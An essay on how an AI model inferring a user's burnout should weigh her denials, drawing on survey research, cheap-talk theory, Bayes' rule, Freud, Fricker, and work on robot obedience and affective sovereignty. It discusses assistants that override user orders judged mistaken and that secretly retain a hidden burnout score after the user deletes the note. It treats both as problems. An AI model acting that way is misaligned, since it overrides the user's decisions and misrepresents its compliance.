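If a system offers only a button marked "wrong", people who want privacy may press it too. Monteiro and colleagues did not test this, but their figures can be used for a rough estimate. Participants rated about 34 inferences as inaccurate. If they had pressed the button for all of those and for the 15 accurate ones that made them uncomfortable, 15 of about 49 presses (31%) would have been false corrections. The real share would probably be lower, because some people would leave an uncomfortable inference alone and because the researchers deliberately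 included the most sensitive inferences. But the false corrections would mostly concern private matters such as emotions and identity, and a model trained on them would lose the most accuracy there.

A second button marked "true, but don't keep this" would help only partly. Pressing it confirms the inference, so a person who doesn't trust the company may prefer to say "wrong". A "remove" button that asks for no explanation avoids this problem, but the developer then learns nothing about whether the inference was accurate.

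The participants judged accuracy themselves, so the study can't show whether some of the 22 supposedly wrong inferences were right. The group was also small, skewed young, and was very familiar with AI. However, interviews with social media users suggest the same conclusion. *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) reports that people saw accurate inferences about their emotions as uncomfortable and as a threat to their agency, and wanted platforms to leave room for ambiguity. For them, a more accurate system would be worse, and they would have more reason to contest it.

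People may also act before there is any inference to reject. Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 Americans for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*. Most expected that if a platform read their emotions, they would post less, post more vaguely or leave. They might not have followed through, but vaguer posts would give the system less information and so make its inferences worse.

### Looking well, to others and to oneself

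The psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished in 1984 between two ways in which people give too flattering an account of themselves. In *impression management*, a person knowingly adjusts what she says to suit an audience. In *self-deception*, she believes the flattering account. His questionnaire measures these separately. Someone who claims never to regret a decision scores towards self-deception, and someone who claims never to swear scores towards impression management. Paulhus found that impression management scores rose when people had to answer publicly instead of anonymously, while self-deception scores changed much less. (The questionnaire isn't a lie detector, since some people really do never swear.)

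If the woman tells her employer's wellness app that she is fine but tells her sister that she cries in the car before work, she is managing an impression. If she tells her sister that she is fine and believes it, she may be deceiving herself. Clinicians who don't notice their own burnout are closer to self-deception. A developer can reduce impression management by changing who sees the answer, but that won't stop self-deception, because people deceive themselves even in a private diary.

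Job applicants are a good group for measuring how far people shift their answers when they have a reason to. Researchers usually measure this with $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores vary). *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies that compared applicants with people who weren't applying for a job. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness ($d = 0.45$) and emotional stability ($0.44$), but only slightly higher on openness ($0.13$) and extraversion ($0.11$). For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the traits by size of difference changed considerably, which suggests that applicants exaggerate whichever traits they think the job requires.

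Applicants may also differ from other people for reasons unrelated to faking. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) avoided this problem by combining studies that had tested the same people both as applicants and when nothing was at stake. It found shifts of 0.59 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). A shift of 0.59 would move an average person to about the 72nd percentile. People instructed to fake can raise their scores by a similar amount, which Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin (1995) put at nearly half a standard deviation.

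Understating burnout by only half a standard deviation can hide most of the people a system is trying to find. Suppose burnout scores follow a bell curve, and an employer's software flags anyone more than one standard deviation above the average. If everyone answers honestly, it flags 16% of staff. If everyone understates their burnout by half a standard deviation, it flags only those who are really more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. They make up 7% of staff, so the software misses more than half of the people it should have flagged.

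People don't all shift their answers by the same amount. If they did, their ranking would stay the same, and a personality test would predict job performance as well for applicants as for existing staff. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues combined the research on this in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* and found that the tests were consistently more valid when less was at stake. An employer therefore can't correct the answers just by shifting each one by half a standard deviation.

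### Performing for the software

Workers also adjust how they look and sound. Sociologists use *emotional labour* to mean the effort of producing the feelings, or at least the expressions, that a job demands, such as a waiter's cheerfulness. Software can now check whether workers make this effort. Tech Brew reports that the insurer MetLife has for years used an AI system that monitors the energy, pace and tone of its call-centre staff's speech and shows a coffee cup on screen when someone sounds tired. In 2026, Burger King began testing a headset that rates how friendly its drive-through workers are.

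Some workers who knew that software was monitoring their emotions told interviewers that they performed for it. A teacher whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons said she controlled both so that the software wouldn't detect stress or her disagreement with a lesson plan. A customer service worker said the system prompted her to smile more when it rated her as not perky enough, and that working under it drained her. Few of the interviewees had knowingly worked with such software, so their accounts show that this happens but not how common it is.

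Participants in a study of emotion recognition software by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues expected to conform by displaying the right emotions, or to refuse the technology, for example by quitting. In The Conversation, Nazanin Andalibi, who studies emotion recognition, quotes a worker with a diagnosed mental health condition who feared that an employer would use the software's inferences to fire them or deny them a raise. That worker would have more to fear from an accurate inference than from a wrong one, so a more accurate system might not change how people respond.

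Performance also makes a false correction harder to detect. If a worker has sounded bright on every call and then rejects the label "exhausted", her calls seem to support her. But the same motive lies behind both the calls and the correction, so they aren't independent evidence. Contesting the label can also reveal more about a worker than the label did. A healthcare worker described a colleague who felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to her employer to explain the negative emotions that software had detected. Someone in that position might reasonably prefer to say the software was mistaken.

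### When the answer decides what happens

Even a person who doesn't care what anyone thinks of her may give a false answer to get a better result. Let $\theta$ be her true state, $r$ the state she reports, $a(r)$ what the system does after that report, and $u(a, \theta)$ how much she values that action given her true state. She has no reason to lie as long as

$$u(a(\theta), \theta) \ge u(a(r), \theta) \quad \text{for every other report } r.$$

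In words, the action that follows the truth must be at least as good for her as the action that follows any other answer.

Suppose the woman is burnt out, and her assistant removes the ambitious project from her plan whenever she agrees that she is. She values keeping the project at 5 and the extra rest at 3 (invented numbers). She gets 3 if she tells the truth and 5 if she says she was only tired. The condition fails, so she has a reason to deny a note she knows is true.

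The assistant's rule gives her this reason to deny being burnt out. If the assistant asked whether she wanted a lighter week, and left the project in unless she said yes, she could admit to being burnt out without losing anything. Even then, she would have the same motive to deny it if she wrongly thought she would lose the project by admitting it.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information messages can convey in a situation like this. They studied *cheap talk*, messages that can be sent without effort or penalty and that the receiver can't check. A correction about a mood, typed into a chat window, is almost pure cheap talk.

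Here is their standard example, adapted to burnout. Let $\theta$ run from 0 (not burnt out) to 1 (completely burnt out), with every level equally likely. The assistant wants to lighten her workload by $\theta$, but she wants it lightened by only $\theta - b$, where $b$ measures how far their aims differ. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the actual reduction and the one they prefer. If the assistant believed her report, she would report a level $b$ too low. If the assistant knew this and added $b$ back, she would report an even lower level, so she wouldn't keep giving reports that are both precise and honest.

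Vague ones can. Crawford and Sobel showed that the scale breaks up into a limited number of ranges, and she can truthfully say only which range she is in. The largest possible number of ranges, $N$, is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

| Difference in aims, $b$ | Most levels of burnout she can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so her answer carries no information |

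When $b$ is 0.10, the two messages might be "I'm coping" and "I'm not coping". The first covers every level from 0 to 0.7, and the assistant responds with the average of that range, 0.35. The second covers 0.7 to 1, and the response is 0.85. At 0.7, she wants 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. Anywhere below that, even at 0.65, she says she is coping. The assistant shouldn't call this a lie, because here "I'm coping" just means "I'm not in the worst 30%".

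People in the model are more calculating than real people. The woman and the assistant both know $b$ and have worked out each other's reasoning, and lying doesn't bother her. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 experiments in which participants could earn more by misreporting something only they had seen, such as a die roll. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. So a developer shouldn't assume that everyone with a motive to mislead will do so. The model is more useful for showing that honesty depends on what the system does with the answer.

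### Training the recommender

People change their feedback to influence what a system will do later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study aimed to learn what music people in general like. Everyone listened for five minutes as a warm-up, then for another five minutes. Between the two sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and gave the rest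 no such information. The player selected songs at random throughout, so differences in the music can't explain differences between the groups.

People who thought that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought that listening time mattered. Following a hint probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the listening-time group used about three fewer likes and dislikes than people who got no information, even though nobody had mentioned those buttons to them.

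The promise of recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

These results show that feedback depends on what people believe about the system, but they don't show that the feedback was false. Someone who presses "like" more often because the button matters may be telling the truth more often. A survey after the experiment gives better evidence of false feedback. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more like it. Another held back likes on songs they enjoyed to avoid filling their feed with similar artists. A third "liked" videos they disliked on YouTube, and "disliked" ones they liked, to stop the algorithm from pigeonholing them.

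About 47% of participants described such a strategy on the platforms they normally use, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These shares are rough because the survey question suggested examples of strategies, and because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers ten times and got quite different results between runs.

A user who rejects a correct inference about her interests resembles the listener who ignores songs she likes. If she removes the inference "enjoys reality TV", she may mean that she doesn't enjoy it, or that she does but wants to see less of it. Both are reasonable requests, but only the first is a correction. Music is a mild case because the listener and the recommender's owner both want her to hear good songs. When the system's owner and the user want different things, people have more to gain from false feedback, though Cen and colleagues didn't test this.

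### Suicidal thoughts that people don't mention

Clinicians have long worried about patients who deny serious distress. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide.

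Only 41% of the people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. The figure was 46% among current and former psychiatric patients and 22% in other settings, such as primary care, prisons and the military.

The studies recorded that 60% of them didn't express suicidal thoughts, which doesn't mean that they had such thoughts and hid them. Suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, and many studies followed people for years, so the thoughts may have begun long after the assessment. Most studies were also unclear about how they had assessed suicidal thoughts, and their results ranged from 0% to 97%. A later suicide is a poor test of what someone was thinking on the day of the assessment. In the studies that followed a group over time, 1.7% of the people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of nine years.

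McHugh and colleagues advise clinicians not to be falsely reassured when a patient doesn't express suicidal thoughts. That advice holds whether or not the patient was hiding something. But a developer can't learn from the study how often people who deny being suicidal are concealing it.

Surveys give more direct evidence of concealment. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, a survey published in 2018, 719 of 14,322 adults reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of those 719, 48% had not disclosed the thoughts to other people, though they reported them on the questionnaire. Another 298 adults declined to answer the question.

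Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) found more openness in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*. Of 1,074 Americans who had ever had suicidal thoughts, 76% had told someone. The two results may be compatible, since people looking back over a lifetime have had longer to tell someone than people looking back over a year. Neither survey could count people who also hid their thoughts from the researchers.

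Some people don't tell even their therapist about suicidal thoughts. In *Non-disclosing youth*, McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 513 young Australians who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional, to find out why some of them hadn't told that professional. The researchers note that young people who do disclose such thoughts prefer to tell friends and family, although professionals are best placed to provide treatment.

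All these people knew what they were hiding, but other patients sincerely believe what they report. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than she has in years and see no sign of illness, so a promise of confidentiality won't make her report one. If a chat assistant inferred from her messages that she was manic, she would probably reject the inference because she believed it was wrong.

### Who will see the answer?

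Soldiers routinely answer questions about their mental health under their own names, so the military is an unusually good place to test how much people's answers depend on who will see them. Fox News describes a comparison among about 3,500 American soldiers who had served in Iraq in 2007 and 2008. They completed the army's standard health assessment, which isn't anonymous, and many also answered an anonymous survey. Soldiers admitted to mental health problems, and to needing help with them, two to four times as often in the anonymous survey as in the standard assessment.

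That roughly matches the earlier calculation, in which understating burnout by half a standard deviation cut the number of people flagged by a factor of 2.4. Christopher Warner, one of the researchers, said that soldiers worried about their careers and about how others would see them. About a fifth of those who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) said they had been uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. But nearly a third of the soldiers invited to take the anonymous survey didn't take it, and those who did may have been more troubled or more willing to talk than the rest.

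*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) found a smaller effect among 611 British personnel serving in Iraq. Every other questionnaire was anonymous, and the rest asked for a name, service number and address. Probable PTSD appeared in 4.8% of the anonymous answers (15 people) and 1.7% of the others (5 people). For common mental disorders, such as anxiety and depression, the rates were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

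Less was at stake for the British soldiers. The researchers promised them all that commanders wouldn't see their answers and that nobody would refer them for treatment, yet adding a name still made a difference. Fear and colleagues suggest that PTSD may seem a greater sign of weakness than other problems. Soldiers who gave their names were also less likely to agree that others would see them as weak if they sought help (34% against 47%), so some may have hidden their fear of stigma as well as their symptoms.

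Both comparisons show that groups answer differently, but not which individuals answered falsely. Nevin could check individual answers by comparing the questionnaires that 15,195 American service members completed before going to Afghanistan with military medical records of recent mental health diagnoses. He found that the questionnaires were a poor way to identify those with a diagnosis. Some people may have misunderstood the question or forgotten a diagnosis, but they also knew that their answers could affect whether they deployed.

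This research concerns questionnaires, and corrections to an AI system's inferences may differ from them. A correction answers a specific statement that the person may find insulting, for one thing. But the same incentives apply, and they suggest how honest to expect someone to be about burnout:

| Who will see it | What the person may want | Likely falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | To keep the job, a project or a good reputation | Denying burnout, unless she is asking for leave |
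| Insurer | A lower price when applying, a payment when claiming | Denying burnout when applying, exaggerating it when claiming |
| Therapist | Help, without losing control of what happens next | Little about ordinary stress, more about thoughts that might lead to hospital |
| Nobody, as in a private diary | To understand herself, or to feel better about herself | Only what she also tells herself |

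An insurer can give people reason to claim a problem as well as to deny one. The same woman could reject the label "burnt out" when she applies for a policy in March and insist on it when she makes a claim in June. A developer who assumed that people always understate their problems would misread her second answer.

A personal assistant is hard to place in the table, because users often don't know who will see what they type. The woman may treat hers like a diary and correct it honestly. If her employer pays for the account, she may answer as though her manager were reading, even if the manager never does. If the company starts sharing its inferences with advertisers, the ratings Monteiro and colleagues collected suggest she will be less comfortable with those inferences, including the accurate ones. She might then start rejecting notes she used to leave alone, even though neither her moods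 nor the assistant's accuracy had changed.

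## How much should a system believe a user who disagrees?

When the woman replies that she was only tired that week, her assistant can treat the reply as evidence rather than believing her completely or ignoring her. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people say such things when they aren't burnt out than when they are.

### What one denial is worth

Suppose that before she replies, the assistant puts the probability that she is burnt out at 0.70. Someone who isn't burnt out would deny the note with probability 0.95. (The other 5% let a wrong note stand, perhaps because they trust the machine.) Let $q$ be the probability that a burnt-out person would deny it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she is burnt out, given her denial:

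$$P(\text{burnt out} \mid \text{denies}) = \frac{0.70\,q}{0.70\,q + 0.30 \times 0.95}$$

The numerator is the probability that she is burnt out and denies it. The denominator adds the probability that she isn't burnt out and denies it. A similar calculation shows what the assistant should believe if she agrees with the note instead:

| Chance that a burnt-out person denies it ($q$) | Belief after a denial | Belief after agreement |
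|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The same reply should make the assistant nearly abandon the note in the first row but hardly change it in the last. The research on denial suggests that $q$ varies greatly with who will see the answer. An employee answering her employer's wellness app is probably closer to the last row than someone writing to a private assistant.

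The *likelihood ratio* of her denial, $q/0.95$, is how many times as probable the denial is if she is burnt out as if she isn't. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.70 to 0.30 by this ratio gives the new odds. The denial is evidence against the note if $q$ is below 0.95 and evidence for it if $q$ is above 0.95. But even if every burnt-out person denied being burnt out, her denial would raise the probability only from 0.70 to 0.71, because nearly everyone who isn't burnt out denies it too.

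The vehemence of a user's denial could in principle be stronger evidence for the inference than the denial is against it. If 20% of burnt-out people reacted furiously to the note and only 5% of other people did, a furious reply would raise the probability of burnout from 0.70 to 0.90. But a developer would need data to support those figures, and people also get angry when a machine is wrong about them.

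It is easy to give repeated denials too much weight. With $q$ at 0.50, a system that treated five denials as five separate pieces of evidence would lower its estimate from 0.70 to about 0.09. But if honesty or embarrassment led her to deny burnout on Monday, the same motive will probably lead her to deny it again on Tuesday, so the later denials add little. The assistant can make the same mistake with its own evidence if it counts five notes from one bad afternoon as five signs of burnout.

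### Freud and the patient's "no"

Psychoanalysts faced this problem long before software developers did. Sigmund Freud's patients often rejected what he told them about their unconscious wishes, and critics complained that these rejections never counted. He answered them in "Constructions in Analysis" (*Konstruktionen in der Analyse*, 1937; English translation in *The International Journal of Psycho-Analysis*, 1938). A scientist he respected had compared his method to "heads I win, tails you lose", because the analyst took a patient's agreement as confirmation and treated any objection as resistance, which also confirmed his view.

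An analyst who counts both a patient's "yes" and "no" as support for his interpretation is making a mistake, even if the interpretation is correct. Probability theory requires the belief someone starts with to equal the average of the beliefs they could end up with, weighted by how likely each answer is. With $q$ at 0.50, the woman will deny the note with probability 0.635, which lowers the assistant's probability to 0.55, or agree with probability 0.365, which raises it to 0.96. The weighted average is 0.70, where it started. So if a "no" raises the probability, a "yes" has to lower it. With $q$ at 0.98, a denial would raise it to 0.71, but agreement would lower it to 0.48.

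Freud did not take a patient's "yes" or "no" to an interpretation at face value. A "yes" meant little by itself, since a patient may agree to stop the analyst from digging further. A "no" meant even less. It could come from resistance or something else in the situation, or the patient might be objecting to what the interpretation left out, since any interpretation covers only part of the truth. Freud looked instead for indirect confirmation, such as slips of the tongue or new memories that fitted the interpretation. He once suggested to a patient that the patient found Freud's fee too high. The patient meant to reply that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but said "ten shillings", a much smaller sum, which Freud took as confirmation. If nothing of the kind followed an interpretation, Freud said, the analyst should conclude that it was wrong and admit this to the patient.

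This reply is consistent, since giving the patient's answer almost no weight amounts to setting $q$ close to 0.95. But this is a bold claim, because it means that patients who have the hidden wish reject the interpretation about as often as patients who don't. The same test applies to the indirect evidence. If a slip about shillings supports the interpretation, the absence of slips has to count against it, at least a little.

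Freud set no deadline for an interpretation to be confirmed, which made it harder to test. He compared the analyst to a servant in a farce by the Austrian playwright Johann Nestroy who answers every question by saying that all will become clear in due course. An assistant that keeps "burnt out" on file until a tired message seems to confirm it has the same problem, because everyone is tired sometimes and such a message will eventually come. A developer could avoid this by having the system record in advance what it expects, such as more complaints about work over the next month, and lower its confidence if they don't appear.

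The accusation fits Freud's earlier practice better than it fits his essay. In a case history published in 1905, he described telling a teenager he called Dora that she was in love with a family friend who had made sexual advances to her. She denied it, and he wrote that a patient's first "no" to a repressed thought shows only that the thought is repressed, and how strongly. Dora ended the treatment after about three months.

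Karl Popper objected that Freud's theory could explain any behaviour. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation (turning an impulse towards something socially valuable). By the calculation above, a theory that makes every outcome equally likely gains no support from any of them.

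Adolf Grünbaum disagreed, arguing in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that Freud's claims could be tested and that Freud had abandoned some of them when the evidence went against him. Grünbaum worried about contamination, because a patient who has heard an interpretation may produce the memories and associations the analyst hopes for, even if the interpretation is false. If patients produced a fitting memory 70% of the time after a true interpretation and 60% after a false one, such a memory would raise the probability that an interpretation is true from 0.70 to only 0.73.

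Grünbaum's objection applies better to an AI system than Popper's does. A developer can easily make the system testable by writing down a value of $q$. Finding evidence unaffected by the system is harder, since people may start to describe themselves in its terms.

### Whose denials get discounted?

A system could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still treat people unfairly through the value of $q$ it uses for each of them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the best-known account of this kind of wrong in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She calls it *testimonial injustice*, which occurs when a hearer believes someone less than she deserves because of a prejudice about the group she belongs to. In one of Fricker's examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Tom Ripley of killing her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

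Suppose a developer's data suggest that 30% of burnt-out men and 70% of burnt-out women deny being burnt out. A man and a woman who have sent the same messages both reply "I'm just tired". The assistant lowers its probability of burnout from 0.70 to 0.42 for him and to 0.63 for her, so it would drop the note about him and keep the one about her.

On Fricker's account, this is unjust only if the hearer's low opinion comes from prejudice rather than an honest mistake. If the two rates were accurate, the difference would be harder to condemn on her grounds, though an honest woman would still be believed less because of what other women do. But the rates probably came from clinicians who decided which denials to believe. If they believed women less, they recorded more women as "in denial", and the system learned their prejudice as a fact about women. People with a psychiatric diagnosis are even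 more vulnerable to being disbelieved, because others may take their disagreement as a symptom.

Fricker asks hearers to notice where prejudice may have lowered their trust and to compensate by raising it, or to suspend judgment. A developer could similarly use one value of $q$ for everyone unless there is evidence for different values that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who was lying. This makes the system less accurate if the groups differ, but keeps it from believing someone less because of who she is.

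### Why the probabilities are hard to learn

A developer might hope to learn $q$ by counting how many users deny the note. Suppose 68% do. If people who aren't burnt out deny it 95% of the time, that figure fits very different situations (the numbers are invented):

| Share of notes that are right | How often burnt-out users deny it | Total denials | Share of deniers who are burnt out |
|---|---|---|---|
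| 30% | 5% | 68% | 2% |
| 60% | 50% | 68% | 44% |
| 90% | 65% | 68% | 86% |

In the first row, the system makes many mistakes and users correct them honestly, while in the last row, the system is nearly always right and most users reject the truth. Data from more users would make the 68% figure more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct.

There is a more general version of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that tries to infer what a person wants from what she does. They describe a person with two unknowns. The *reward function* $R$ represents what she wants, and the *planner* $p$ turns her wants into behaviour, including every bias and lapse along the way. Her observed behaviour $\pi$ is the result:

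$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner (a way of turning wants into behaviour) connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Suppose a woman works late every night. She may want to do well and be acting sensibly, want to rest and be failing at it, or want nothing in particular and work late out of habit. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even if the system knows exactly how she would behave in every situation.

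Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either, which is the paper's main result. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A sensible account of a person gives her wants $R$ and a planner $p$. Reversing both gives an account in which she wants the opposite of $R$ and is so irrational that she systematically pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel, so both accounts predict the same behaviour. The second account is absurd, but it needs only a few more symbols than the first, so it is about as simple.

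According to the paper, some explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. One is that the person wants exactly what she does at each moment and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with arguments rather than a full proof, pointing out that an accurate description of human biases requires a lot of information. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since any explanation can be short in a sufficiently odd one.

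People judge all the time what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, such as what normally counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*, and think a system needs a few of them before it can learn the rest from data.

The theorem concerns preferences, but the same problem arises when a user disputes what a system has inferred about her mood. Her true state takes the place of $R$, and her habits of reporting take the place of $p$. Typing "I'm not burnt out" is also behaviour, and it fits both a rested person who is candid and an exhausted person who isn't. A developer who treats sincere statements as usually true is making a good normative assumption, but one that users' messages alone can't prove.

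A language model probably picks up many such assumptions from its training text, since people often write about one another's motives. This makes the absurd explanations unlikely in practice, but it also means the model relies on the views of the people who wrote the text, including their ideas about whose denials to believe.

### Obeying or inferring

When the woman tells the assistant to put the ambitious project in her plan, she gives an order and also reveals something about herself. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when a machine serves a person better by following her orders and when by inferring what she wants.

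In their model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what she values. At each step she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Every action $a$ has measurable features $\phi(a)$, and $\theta$ records how much she cares about each one, so the action is worth $\theta \cdot \phi(a)$ to her. She sometimes orders something that isn't best for her. The chance of a given order is

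$$P(\text{orders } a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \phi(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large, her orders are random. An obedient robot follows every order. An inferring robot estimates $\theta$ from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best by that estimate.

An obedient robot carries out every mistaken order its user gives, while a robot that infers what she wants can learn from many orders that one of them was a slip. If she has kept her mornings free for 40 weeks and one day books a call for 9 a.m., she may have meant 9 p.m. Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal inferring robot does at least as well as the obedient one on average, and that it always obeys only if the user never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying,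 but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

That proof assumes the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the researchers removed some of the features the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still ended up with the full advantage over an obedient robot.

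A missing feature could do harm in the burnout example. Suppose the assistant's model of the user covers only working hours and deadlines, and she keeps putting the project back in her plan because a close friend leads it. If the project means longer hours and tighter deadlines, no sensible weighting of the two explains her choice. The assistant would treat each request as a mistake, however often she repeated it. Milli and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a robot that infers a person's preferences never follows an order that no preferences in its model could justify.

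They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and after each one it calculates what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received. With an adequate model and a cautious way of estimating $\theta$, it would nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying.

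That cautious method, called maximum likelihood, picks the $\theta$ that makes her orders most probable. Another advantage is that a wrong value of $\beta$ doesn't change what the robot does. The theoretically ideal robot lacks this protection, and so does the burnout calculation, where raising $q$ from 0.10 to 0.90 raises the answer from 0.20 to 0.69.

Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their model assumes that the person always knows what she values and has no reason to mislead the robot, which may not hold when an assistant infers burnout. This weakens the case for accepting her denial as true much more than it weakens the case for obeying her, because an assistant that knows her only from chats is certain to be missing features of her life.

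### Keeping a doubt and complying anyway

The assistant can think that she is probably burnt out and still leave the project in her plan. How sure it needs to be depends on the action. If she is burnt out, the action brings a gain $G$, and if she isn't, it has a cost $C$. With $p$ as the probability that she is burnt out, the action is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{C + G}$$

Some invented values show how far apart the thresholds can be:

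| Action | Gain if she is burnt out | Cost if she isn't | Worthwhile when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask gently how she has been sleeping | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Suggest a lighter week | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Remove the project without asking | 5 | 30 | 0.86 |

If her denial lowers the assistant's estimate from 0.70 to 0.20, a gentle question is still justified. If the estimate falls only to 0.55, a suggestion is justified too. Even 0.70 was too low to justify removing the project, so whether the assistant believes her doesn't affect that decision.

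When a mistake could be fatal, asking a question can be justified even if the user is very unlikely to be at risk. If asking someone about suicidal thoughts could do a thousand times more good than harm from annoyance, it is worthwhile even when the chance that they have such thoughts is only about 0.1%. This doesn't justify asking every day, because each repetition is more annoying and less likely to get a new answer.

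Harms and benefits aren't the only considerations. At a probability of 0.95, the formula would let the assistant remove the project, but how she spends her week is still her decision. R. S. Kim's *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* makes the general point that a system may have enough evidence to suggest a hypothesis without having enough legitimacy to act on it.

An assistant can act on a correction it doubts, but keeping a note is also an action. If the woman deletes "feels burnt out at work" and the assistant stores a hidden burnout score of 0.55 in its place, it hasn't complied. It can still form a new impression from what she writes next. If it still has doubts, it should avoid saying "You're right" and can instead say "I've removed the note and kept the project in", which is true whether or not it agrees with her.

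### Making contradiction expensive

Kim proposes that people should remain the final interpreters of their own emotions, and calls this *affective sovereignty*. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim traces the idea to a job candidate whom a system rejected after scoring her "enthusiasm" as low from a video interview. She said she had been nervous, and that restraint is a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to dispute the score.

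Kim wants to build this authority into what a system optimises. An ordinary emotion classifier tries to minimise its prediction errors. Kim adds two further costs:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{prediction loss} + \text{override cost} + \text{manipulation penalty}$$

The system incurs the override cost when it contradicts what the user says she feels, and the manipulation penalty when it influences her emotions by coercion or deception.

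A small example shows what an override cost does. Say that either kind of mistake costs 1, and that contradicting the user costs an extra $k$. Accepting her denial has an expected cost of $p$, the probability that she is burnt out after all. Contradicting her costs $(1-p) + k$. The system should therefore contradict her only if

$$p > \frac{1+k}{2}$$

With no penalty for overriding the user ($k = 0$), the system contradicts her whenever the probability that its inference is correct is above 0.50. At $k = 0.5$ the probability has to reach 0.75, and at $k = 1$ or more the system never contradicts her. The developer chooses $k$ on ethical grounds, so the system can defer to users without assuming that they are always right about themselves.

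The system can also ask the user to decide. If asking her carries a penalty of 0.1 in this example and $k$ is 0.5, the system asks whenever $p$ is above 0.1. A penalty for overriding her can therefore make the system ask very often.

This is roughly what happened when Kim simulated the full design. It passes each inference through a series of checks for uncertainty, for the user's stated rules and for signs of coercion, and refers doubtful cases to the user, who can confirm, correct or decline the system's reading. Her rules might forbid emotion inference in some settings, for example, or limit how often the system may interrupt. The checks had these effects:

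| Measure | Without the checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system contradicts the user's self-report | 32.4% | 14.1% |
| How often it repeats an error after a correction | 36.4% | 13.2% |

The system referred about 70% of decisions to the user. Kim regards this as respect rather than a flaw, but it could mean a lot of questions. If the assistant drew ten inferences about the woman's mood in a day, it would ask her about seven of them.

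The high referral rate also makes the first row hard to interpret. If the measure counts referred cases as cases without a contradiction, then referring 70% of them at random would have cut the contradiction rate from 32.4% to about 10%, lower than the 14.1% in the simulation. If it counts only the cases the system decided itself, the checks did help it choose which cases to decide. The simulation involved no real users. Kim has planned a study with 48 people but had not run it when the results came out.

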